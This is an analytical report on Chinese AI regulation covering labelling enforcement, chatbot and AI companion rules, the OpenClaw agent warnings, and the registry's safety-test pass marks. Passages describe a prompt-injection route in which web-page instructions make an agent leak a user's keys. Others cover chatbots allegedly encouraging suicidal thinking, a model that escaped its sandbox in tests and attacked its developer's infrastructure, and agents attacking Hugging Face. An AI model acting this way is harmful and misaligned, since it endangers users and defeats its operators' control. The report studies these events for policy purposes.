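| March, by six platforms | 37,000 | 3,400 | Unlabelled AI videos, invented scenes and staged marketing |
| May, since January | 520,000 | 68,000 | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos |
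| 2 September | 5.61 million | 49,000 | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, all involving AI |

These figures may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. The campaign's 5.61 million items include material that would be illegal even with a label, such as sexual content harmful to minors, so the total is not a count of missing labels. Xinhua also does not say how many of the more than 2,400 websites and apps the campaign dealt with had broken the labelling rules.

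The totals also lack a denominator. Qian writes that people upload more than 130 million videos to the Chinese internet every day. The number of items removed in the whole campaign is less than a twentieth of one day's uploads, although most uploads break no rule and many of the removed items were not videos. A rising count could mean that regulators are looking harder, that people are posting more fakes, or both.

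The labelling figures have the same weakness. According to Xinhua, the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, while leading social media platforms added prominent labels to more than 220 million. The first number includes generated text, much of which people probably never publish. Neither number measures how many AI-generated posts went unlabelled.

Observers outside the government have found plenty of gaps. In early June 2026, after a new campaign had begun, Qian found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and the social network Rednote. A researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk had noticed unlabeled videos on Rednote in February. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* notes that ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 was attracting attention that month because users could download its videos without watermarks,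 just as the CAC announced its removals. Xinhua's own reporters found tools for removing labels on sale from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), although Article 18 had banned removal since 2023. Experts told them that the penalties were still unclear.

Detection software cannot close these gaps. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% when AI had altered part of a real photo. Some writers and artists also complain that platforms have marked work they made themselves as AI-generated, and artists have started to livestream themselves drawing to prove otherwise. China has no binding standard for how accurate a platform's detection must be, so a platform can miss many fakes without falling below a required level.

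None of this provides a compliance rate. A better method is to post AI-generated content and check whether platforms label it, as Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has done outside China. Its staff published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, about a third. Pinterest did best on images, correctly labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. These platforms do not operate under China's labelling measures, so Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, may do better.

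## Chatbots, AI companions and agents: rules written without a major scandal at home

Like the labelling measures of 2025, other Chinese AI rules have appeared without a major scandal at home. Regulators wrote rules for chatbots in 2023 after ChatGPT became popular, and rules for AI companions in 2026 after deaths linked to chatbots in the United States. Also in 2026, as the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly, they issued warnings and then a policy document on agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. In all three cases, much of the impetus came from abroad, and officials also wanted Chinese companies to develop the technology.

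### ChatGPT and the draft of April 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, China's new deep synthesis rules already covered AI-written text. On 11 April 2023, three months after those rules took effect, the CAC published draft rules for much of the same technology. Baidu and Alibaba had introduced their own chatbots by then. Hogan Lovells' *China's proposals to regulate generative AI* (2023), a law firm's briefing, attributed the new draft to the worldwide popularity of chatbots. Rajah & Tann's *Legal Updates for May 2023* (2023) also linked it to ChatGPT. Both firms inferred the motive from the timing, but the inference is strong because the CAC had just finished a rule on generated content and had no other obvious reason to write another.

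As with the news app Toutiao, there was no editor to hold responsible if a chatbot gave a politically unacceptable answer. The draft therefore made the company that offered a chatbot responsible, as the producer, for everything the chatbot generated. It also made companies responsible for the legality of their training data, the text and images from which a model learns.

Article 4 of the draft, in the English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Translation*, required generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer could fully meet this requirement, because a language model composes text from statistical patterns in its training data and sometimes produces plausible falsehoods. A strict reading of the article would therefore have made every chatbot illegal.

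### What changed by July

The CAC and six other agencies issued the final measures in July 2023, effective 15 August. Comparing the English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with the draft shows how much the agencies relaxed the rules.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
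| Quality of training data | Companies must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Research and development | Covered, at least on one reading | Exempt if the company does not offer the service to the public in mainland China |
| Prohibited output | Filter it and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, correct it by retraining or other means, and report it to the authorities; no deadline |
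| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | Companies must sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Overreliance and addiction | Companies must protect all users | Companies must protect minors |
| Fines | 10,000–100,000 yuan where other laws are silent | None beyond those in other laws |

The three-month deadline would have been hard to meet because retraining a model to avoid one kind of answer does not guarantee it will never give that answer again. Under the final text, a company must still make corrections, but it can use methods other than retraining and take longer. The new duty to report illegal content to the authorities is stricter than anything in the same article of the draft.

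The change in scope may be smaller than it looks in English. In Huang and colleagues' translation, the draft applies to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering only companies that develop or use such products to serve the public. The final text removed this ambiguity by explicitly exempting companies, universities and other bodies that do not offer their technology to the public. A laboratory that is training or testing a model therefore does not have to comply with the measures until it releases a service. The measures also do not cover accidents during internal testing, such as the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

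Dropping the fines made little practical difference. The draft would have imposed fines of at most about $14,000, only where no other law set a penalty, and only if a company refused to make corrections or the case was serious. Regulators can still order a company to suspend its service, which would cost a large chatbot provider far more.

The agencies barely changed the draft's political requirements. Chatbots still had to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion or separatism. The final text also added a power for the CAC to have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules.

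### Competitiveness and the softer text

TAGAlliances (2023), an association of professional firms, called the final measures softer and friendlier to business and innovation. New provisions reflect the same priorities. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and calls for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Articles 5 and 6 encourage companies to share computing power, build public collections of training data and develop their own chips. Article 19 requires officials who inspect a model to keep trade secrets confidential.

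The list of signatories suggests who may have asked for these changes. The CAC published the draft alone, but four agencies with reasons to promote AI also signed the final text: the economic planning agency and the ministries of science, education and industry. The police ministry and the broadcasting regulator signed too. No drafter is on record saying which agency requested which change, so the list is weaker evidence than the testimony about the delivery riders' clause.

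Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe a broader trend of Chinese regulators making AI rules easier to comply with over three years, to avoid damaging the country's competitiveness. They add that Chinese companies still carried perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world. Concern about competitiveness explains the exemption for research well, but it is less needed to explain the change to the accuracy requirement. Even if China had no foreign competitors, experts could have told the CAC that nobody could meet the original requirement.

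The lack of a scandal probably made these changes easier. In 2016 the outcry over Wei Zexi's death had weakened internet companies' objections to the advertising measures, whereas in 2023 the public was not blaming a Chinese chatbot company for a death. But even when there is a scandal, public anger seems to protect mainly the clauses that deal with its cause. Despite the anger over delivery riders, the final rule on recommendation algorithms dropped its ban on discriminatory user tags, while the clause on workers survived and became more specific.

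### How deaths in the United States entered the Chinese debate

AI companions are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or relative. The 2023 measures required companies to prevent minors from becoming addicted to generative AI, but Singer and Sheehan found no detailed requirements or enforcement afterwards. On 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft rules specifically for such services.

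Two American cases had made the dangers widely known. A teenager in Florida killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the chatbot had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and the parties later settled. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and then himself, and a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. Neither the settlement nor the pending lawsuit proves that the chatbots caused the deaths.

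According to Singer and Sheehan, people in Chinese policy circles often cited the Character.AI case when they discussed these risks. This attention prompted a leading Chinese standards body to include addiction to human-like AI, and the technology's influence on users' behaviour, in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures released in September 2025. Three months later, the CAC's draft turned some of those concerns into duties for companies.

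The official explanation of the draft also referred to foreign cases. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises an accompanying commentary by Li Qiangzhi, a deputy director at a research institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. Li cited the lawsuits against Character.AI and the heavy penalties that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on Replika, another companion service. He also mentioned new state laws in California and New York and investigations by the US Federal Trade Commission.

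This is unusually direct evidence that foreign incidents influenced a Chinese rule. The draft's detailed instructions for conversations about suicide and self-harm are also consistent with that influence, since they go well beyond China's earlier concern with screen time. However, other parts of the draft have domestic precedents. China already limited the hours that minors could play video games, kept phones out of schools and required mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents could switch on. Regulators could have extended those measures to chatbots even if there had been no deaths abroad.

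Chinese regulators may also have borrowed from foreign laws. California's law, signed in October 2025, requires reminders to take a break after three hours, while the Chinese draft required them after two. Singer and Sheehan think such similarities might not be a coincidence, because Chinese AI policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful. To enforce the rules, California allows users to sue for damages, whereas China relies on the CAC to supervise companies and on technical standards to set out what they should do.

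Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that China had not yet had a comparably publicised case. Chinese users may still have come to harm. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, cited media reports that "extreme" incidents involving human-like services had accelerated demand for regulation, but did not say where they occurred. Censors or companies could also have kept a Chinese case quiet. A foreign death is easier for officials to discuss, because it does not implicate a Chinese company or the agency that was supposed to supervise it.

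### The companion rules from draft to final text

The public could comment on the draft until 25 January 2026, according to the notice reprinted by Huanqiu. On 10 April the CAC issued the final rules jointly with the planning agency, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator. They came into force on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, concluded that the final rules were generally easier for companies to follow than the draft but stricter about children. A Japanese translation of the full final text by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) shows several more changes.

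| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users | Those that do so continuously; ordinary tools for work, study, research and customer service are exempt |
| A user who speaks of suicide | A human must take over the conversation, and the company must contact a guardian or emergency contact | The company must intervene, for example by offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
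| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No specific ban; a guardian must consent to companionship services | Banned |
| Other human-like services for minors | A guardian must consent to companionship services at any age under 18 | A guardian must consent if the user is under 14 |
| Virtual relatives for older users | Banned | No ban |
| Training models on users' conversations | Only with separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
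| Fines | None | 10,000–100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers |

The draft defined its scope so broadly that it could have covered almost any public chatbot, since most imitate human conversation and will respond emotionally if a user asks them to. The final rules therefore apply only to "continuous" emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) contrasts this narrow scope with the broader generative AI measures of 2023.

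The new definition still leaves some cases unclear. An office assistant or tutoring program is exempt only if it does not provide continuous emotional interaction, and the rules do not specify how long or how often someone must interact with it for this to count as continuous. The same general-purpose chatbot might be a regulated service for someone who confides in it every night but not for someone who uses it only to write emails.

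Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, had proposed a technical test while the draft was under discussion. According to Singer and Sheehan, a conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it responds in a structured, empathetic style. The test would regulate a type of behaviour rather than a category of product. TC260 asked for contributions to a supporting standard before the CAC finished the rules.

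### Replacing the human operator

Requiring a human to take over a conversation about suicide would have been expensive for a service with millions of users, who may need help at any hour. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Singer and Sheehan cite, objected that it could make the situation worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation that a distressed person had believed was private.

Article 13 of the final rules instead requires companies to respond in stages. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must promptly generate calming messages and encourage the person to seek help. If there are clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, the company must help the user or take other necessary measures, and must promptly notify a guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when a user is suffering or about to suffer a serious financial loss.

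The final text goes further than the draft in one respect. Article 12 now requires companies to ask all users for their age and for details of guardians or emergency contacts, while the draft required those details only for minors and older people. This shifted much of the responsibility from a company's staff to a user's family. It is cheaper for companies, but a notification could harm users whose relatives are part of the problem. Companies must also protect users' privacy while identifying risks, but the rules do not explain how to balance this with the duty to notify.

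### Protecting children and conversation data

The ban on virtual partners for minors closely matches the danger alleged in the Florida case, where a teenager had formed an emotional bond with an AI character. CGTN reported that a CAC official justified the rules partly by citing growing concern about mental well-being, and also praised AI's uses in education and care for older people. The final text added a ban on generating content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour, experience extreme emotions or develop bad habits. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

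The rules became more lenient for older teenagers in other ways. A 16-year-old can now use a human-like service without a guardian's consent, as long as it does not offer a virtual relationship. Geopolitechs had criticised the draft for letting parents demand the deletion of such a teenager's entire chat history, even if the teenager objected. The final text lets users copy or delete their conversations and drops guardians' separate right to have them deleted. It also uses the age limit of 14 from China's data protection law, which avoids some conflicts with that law.

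Companies benefited most from the change on training data. Chinese standards had allowed developers to train models on users' conversations unless a user opted out, and almost all developers did so. The draft would have required each user's separate consent, which Geopolitechs expected to make such data almost impossible to obtain. In February, Singer and Sheehan called this provision "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely", because it would hurt China's competitiveness in AI. The final rules softened it two months later. Because Singer and Sheehan predicted the change, it supports their explanation better than if they had explained it afterwards. Under the final rules, many conversations may still contain sensitive information that requires consent, since people often tell companions about their health and other intimate matters.

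Fines were dropped from the 2023 measures but added to the companion rules, even though several of the same economic agencies co-signed both. This does not fit a simple account in which those agencies weaken the CAC's proposals. Singer and Sheehan suggest that China's rapid progress in AI had made regulators somewhat more confident about imposing burdens on companies. The maximum fine is still small, at about $28,000, and it applies only if a company refuses to make corrections, or if the case is serious or involves actual harm. The privacy association IAPP called the rules one of the first comprehensive national policies on companions and chatbots.

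### OpenClaw warnings alongside local subsidies

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. Users give it tasks through messaging apps, and it can read their files, open a browser, run programs or book a restaurant. Chinese users nicknamed it "lobster" because of its logo. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks* cites a blog post in which Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw's website attracted 2 million visitors in a single week.

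The main danger comes from OpenClaw's combined ability to access private data, read material from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them and send out the user's system keys. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) also describes malicious add-ons that steal passwords, and the risk that the agent will misunderstand an order and delete important emails.

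The authorities responded mainly with advice:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry | Warned about badly configured installations |
| 10 March | National computer emergency team | Issued a risk alert about default settings |
| By 11 March | Chinese authorities, according to unnamed sources | Restricted installation in state bodies and state-owned companies |
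| 11 March | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Published "six dos and six don'ts" |
| 17 March | Ministry of State Security | Published a safety manual |
| 22 March | National computer emergency team | Published detailed guidance for different groups |
| 8 May | CAC, planning agency and industry ministry | Issued policy opinions on AI agents in general |

In its first warning about OpenClaw, the industry ministry said it had found people running the software with inadequate security settings. VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* dates the warning to 5 February. The ministry advised organisations to check whether their installations were exposed to the public internet and to control who could use them, but it did not ban the software.

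In March the computer emergency team called OpenClaw's default security "extremely fragile" (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). The industry ministry then used its database to recommend official updates and the principle of least privilege, or giving an agent only the access it needs for a task, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The state security ministry warned users that intruders could take over their devices (MLex, *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*, 2026). The computer emergency team's later guidance set out separate expectations for users, companies, cloud providers and developers (MLex, *China issues detailed AI agent OpenClaw guidance as regulators deepen intervention*, 2026).

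The limits on state employees went beyond advice. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cited unnamed people familiar with the notices. Some employees could not install OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only needed approval first, and several organisations told staff to report existing installations for security checks. One person said a ban also covered the families of military personnel. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* therefore suggests a more uniform ban than Bloomberg's sources described.

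Meanwhile, local governments were offering companies subsidies to use the software. Liao and Chen report that a high-technology zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in computing vouchers for OpenClaw projects. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, offered up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects, and the cities of Wuxi and Changshu also announced support. Tencent and the AI developers Moonshot and MiniMax let users install the software with one click. MiniMax's share price had risen by nearly 640% in the two months since its stock market listing, partly because of enthusiasm for the software.

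The two policies were partly compatible. The restrictions protected government offices and banks, where a leak could damage the state, and the subsidies supported businesses that might create new products. But a subsidised company faced the same security flaws as a bank. Some brokerages were already testing OpenClaw for organising data and writing reports, while banks strictly limited such tools on their internal networks.

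There had been incidents but no major scandal. One user said that OpenClaw had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to a messaging service. In China, a developer wrote that a friend had left his browser open to the internet while using the agent, and that fraudsters then charged the friend's credit card nearly to its limit. The February warning came from a technical check of how people had configured the software. So Chinese agencies can identify a danger through security monitoring as well as through the CAC's surveillance of public opinion.

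### Whether the opinions on agents are binding

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry published *Implementation Opinions* on the use and development of AI agents. The full English version in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) shows that the document sets policy and creates no enforceable duties for companies. It has no penalties or effective date, and it cites only a State Council policy called "AI+", which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. The rules on AI companions, by contrast, have an order number, a list of the laws they rest on, a penalty article and a starting date of 15 July.

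The English version often uses "shall", which can make it resemble a law, but most sentences with that word assign tasks to government agencies or set broad goals, such as studying security technologies and encouraging industry associations to write their own rules. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) called the document "guidelines", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) described it as "high-level opinions". Companies may still choose to follow it, as with other guiding opinions.

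Its 38 tasks reflect the same mix of promotion and caution as the response to OpenClaw. Nineteen concern uses of agents, from factories and farms to courts and hospitals, while ten deal with security and governance. One of the ten is to set clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those it may make alone. Users should keep the final say over what an agent does by itself. Outside those ten, a task on developers' tools calls for software that can detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour.

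The opinions do not mention OpenClaw. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) translates the CAC's explanation, in which an official cites the rapid spread of agents and the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. The official names no incident and presents the document as a way to carry out the AI+ policy. That policy dates from August 2025, three months before OpenClaw's release, and aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and other new AI applications by 2027.

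TC260 had also made agent safety one of its six AI safety priorities for 2026. Concordia AI attributes a surge in attention and several of the warnings to OpenClaw, but given the earlier plans, OpenClaw was probably not the original reason for the opinions, though it may have made them more urgent. Because the agencies published no earlier draft or timetable, there is no reliable way to estimate how much sooner the opinions appeared.

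The security tasks depend on further work. Regulators are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors, and may require companies to register and test their products and recall faulty ones. For entertainment and office work, the opinions rely mainly on companies' own assessments and on supervision by platforms. In a report that spring, TC260 identified 11 threats to agent security and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the following one to two years. Concordia AI expects the first standard to be a general framework for agent security and the others to include testing methods.

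## How a filing requirement became a check on model releases

The opinions on AI agents left most registration and testing for later. China already registers and tests chatbots through the algorithm registry. The registry began as a record of software that companies were already running, but regulators now use it to decide whether a company may release a new chatbot to the public.

### From search results to chatbots

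The earliest public call Sheehan found for such a registry came out of the Baidu affair. At a forum of internet policy experts in 2016, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm, and argued that without one, neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. In 2019 Liu went further and told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms to the public.

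New York City may have been another source for China's registry. While the CAC was consulting experts on its recommendation algorithm rule, one of them pointed to the city's new directory of algorithms used by its agencies. One entry described a model that assessed teachers by comparing their pupils' results with predictions based on the pupils' earlier results, disabilities and economic disadvantage. The public part of China's registry contains similar descriptions. But New York's directory helps citizens oversee their government, while China's registry covers companies and gives the state much more information than it gives citizens.

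The CAC could also have had the idea without either precedent. Chinese agencies have long kept registers of construction projects, books and the colours of cars, and the CAC set one up for blockchain services in 2019. The Baidu scandal may have given regulators the idea of registering algorithms, but they did not act on it for another five years.

The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms created the registry for algorithms with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning they could influence what many people think or do. Companies had to file within ten working days of starting a service, so regulators might learn about an algorithm only after its launch. The first batch of algorithms made public, in August 2022, ranged from search filters to software that recommended parenting tips.

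The public entries contained little more than a simple description. Privately, companies also had to tell the CAC which datasets they had used for training and whether the input included biometric or identity information, and they had to upload a security self-assessment. Officials did not always understand the answers. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain algorithms to the CAC at one meeting.

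The deep synthesis rules extended the registry to companies that supply the underlying technology to other services. The generative AI measures of July 2023 then required chatbot providers to meet the existing filing duties, without explicitly changing the procedure. But regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which they at first settled in informal talks with each company. In October 2023, TC260 published a draft standard with pass marks. The registry had become close to a licensing system, mainly because officials had changed how they used it.

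### What happens to a filing

The duty applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, explains that these companies must complete the filing and any required security assessment before launch. This is the main practical difference from the 2021 rule, which let companies file afterwards.

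Under the TC260 standard, the company does much of the testing itself. It builds its own bank of test questions, checks the model's answers and keeps records of its training data. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check the results. Self-testing saves officials work, but it also gives companies an incentive to choose easy questions.

The CAC runs the filing and assessment procedures. Article 25 of the recommendation algorithm rule gives regulators 30 working days to register a complete filing, or to refuse an incomplete one and explain why. This deadline offers companies little certainty if officials can keep asking for changes before they accept a filing.

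Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the generative AI measures took effect, according to *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), by the independent researcher Collin Hogue-Spears. The 16 days don't show how long the review took, because Baidu had introduced the chatbot months earlier. By April 2025, 346 generative AI services had filed. The system evidently lets many services through, but it is hard to judge how strict it is without knowing how many filings regulators refused or companies abandoned.

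A company whose filing is not accepted can change its model and try again. If it launches anyway, it risks penalties. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against missing filings and other violations, and in June it set up a platform where the public could report companies. The Sichuan chatbot that regulators took offline that year had not undergone the required security assessment.

### The pass marks

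The current tests are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, along with universities and a police research institute. It is a recommended standard, but regulators can use it when they judge a filing.

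The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

| What the test measures | October 2023 draft | Current pass mark | Minimum sample now |
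|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Less than 4% objectionable content in each dataset | At least 96% acceptable when people check, and 98% when software checks | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, for people; 10% of the data for software |
| Answers to risky questions | More than 90% acceptable | At least 90% acceptable in both human and software checks | 1,000 questions for each check |
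| Questions the model should refuse | Limits on refusals | At least 95% refused | 300 questions |
| Questions the model should answer | Limits on refusals | At most 5% refused | 300 questions |

The draft figures come from Sheehan. The main pass marks barely changed between the draft and the final standard, because 4% objectionable content is the same as 96% acceptable content. Companies therefore had about two years to prepare for them before the final standard took effect.

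A company that wants to launch a text chatbot might consider training it on posts from an online forum. It checks 500 posts and finds illegal or harmful content in 30, or 6%. The limit for a single source is 5%, so the company may not collect the forum's data. It uses a news archive instead and filters the text. Reviewers then read 4,000 random items from the training data, and no more than 160 may be unacceptable. If the company has 50 million documents, its software must also check at least 5 million and may flag no more than 100,000.

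Once the company has trained the model, reviewers ask it 1,000 risky questions and find 80 unacceptable answers. The other 92% are acceptable, so the model passes, and it also passes a separate check by software. It then refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer, or 8%, so it fails. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive topic. The company would have to make the model less cautious without letting too many bad answers through.

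The 90% pass mark is an average across all the risks, so it can hide a serious weakness in one of them. A question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 need to concern danger to someone's physical or mental health. A random selection of 1,000 would include about ten of those 20, and a model could answer all ten dangerously and lose only one percentage point.

### What the tests do not cover

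None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to break into computer systems, help someone make a biological weapon or evade its operators' control. A question about malware might count under illegal content or national security, but the test would assess only the model's answer, not whether the model could find and exploit a flaw by itself. The standard does require companies to look for backdoors (hidden weaknesses planted in a model) and to defend against malicious inputs, but these measures mostly protect the model from attackers.

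The emphasis reflects what Chinese regulators mean by safety. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a related draft on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

Under the 2023 exemption for non-public models, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before regulators had any reason to test it. Rules on AI ethics reviews, in force since March 2026, partly fill this gap. Legal 500 reports that most AI activities now need approval from an organisation's own ethics committee, and outside experts may have to review highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. But an internal committee is less independent than a regulator, and these reviews do not test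 for dangerous capabilities.

Regulators can also miss updates. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found that the registry tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Few developers filed again when they updated their models in 2022 and 2023. The current standard requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessment after an important update, but a company could still release a much more capable model under an old entry.

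Downloadable models are harder to control. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the model without the developer's filters or retrain it to remove its refusals. The standard requires services that run on a user's own device to filter content, keep logs and install security updates, but a developer cannot impose those conditions on people who have downloaded the weights, or recall the weights once they are published.

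The commerce ministry has begun to build a separate check on such transfers. On 16 October 2026, it and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data and from agents that serve national defence or critical information infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when companies deploy models containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreign customers use a model over the internet.

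Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases, so the ministry would know about these releases but would not normally stop them, much as the CAC's registry worked at first. Officials could later make the licences harder to get. However, the draft is mainly about keeping valuable technology in China, and a dangerous model could still be available to everyone inside the country.

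### Whether China can already hold back a dangerous model

Hogue-Spears argues that China would need to add little to its existing system to control a model like Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. The CAC already reviews chatbots before release. TC260 could write new standards defining which capabilities require closer review and what evidence a company must submit. Regulators could then attach conditions to a registration, such as limiting a model to approved organisations or requiring a new review after retraining. Hogue-Spears expects them to start with controlled tests at government agencies and trusted institutions, then allow monitored online access, and finally allow the release of a reduced version to consumers.

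The registry's history supports this argument. Within about two years, regulators extended it from recommendation algorithms to AI-generated media and then made registration a condition for launching chatbots. They now have a firmer legal basis for adding safety tests, because the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025, calls for stronger risk prevention and security supervision of AI.

But the existing filing duty depends on whether the public uses a model and whether it could influence opinion. A hacking tool sold only to other businesses might not have to be filed, and a model that never leaves the laboratory certainly would not. To cover those cases, regulators would have to change the exemptions they wrote in 2023, a bigger step than adding a test to an existing form. Hogue-Spears also concedes that open weights would be the hardest case, because free downloads have been China's most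 successful way of spreading its models abroad.

Recent releases are further evidence against the argument. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, noted that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had been released without visible scrutiny, even though Mythos had already shown what such models might do. The government did not appear to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities. Developers regularly talk to regulators in private, so there may have been checks that outsiders could not see. The newsletter's writers disagreed about what would happen when a Chinese model reached Mythos's level. One gave a 65% chance to a staged release that began with ministries and trusted companies, while another thought a secret model was the most likely of three outcomes, at 45%.

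Officials were at least considering stronger limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described talks that month with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, prompted partly by concern about Mythos. The state can also stop a company without a new rule, as it showed when it blocked downloads of Toutiao in 2018. It can therefore delay a release, but it is less clear that regulators would recognise a dangerous model in time to do so.

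By December 2026 this was a practical problem. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) describes tests in which MiniMax found that its new model M4 could combine software flaws to escape a sandbox (a closed test environment) and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax said it had restricted some capabilities in the public version and would offer them only to a limited group of approved Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek had just published a policy setting stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Regulators may have encouraged these steps privately, but MiniMax discovered M4's abilities through its own tests, which the 2025 standard does not require.

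## How much scandals explain, compared with other causes and other disasters

Domestic scandals influenced about half of the main Chinese internet and AI rules issued since 2016, but they probably triggered only one. The table counts days from when each event became widely known. For Wei Zexi, that is about 30 April 2016, when the press began covering his story, not 12 April, when he died. "First order" means the first known demand on companies, including summonses and official guidance.

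| Rule | Event | Days to first order | Days to the rule | Earlier draft or plan | Likely role of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search rules, June 2016 | Wei Zexi's death | 9 | 56 | No known draft, but a speech by Xi | Triggered the rule |
| Advertising measures, July 2016 | Wei Zexi's death | 9 | 65 | Draft of July 2015 | Sped it up |
| Audiovisual rules, November 2019 | Release of Zao | 4 | 80 | Committee work from early 2019 | Probably sped it up |
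| Likeness clause in the civil code, May 2020 | Face-swapped television clip, February 2019 | None known | About 450 | Code already under revision | Added a clause |
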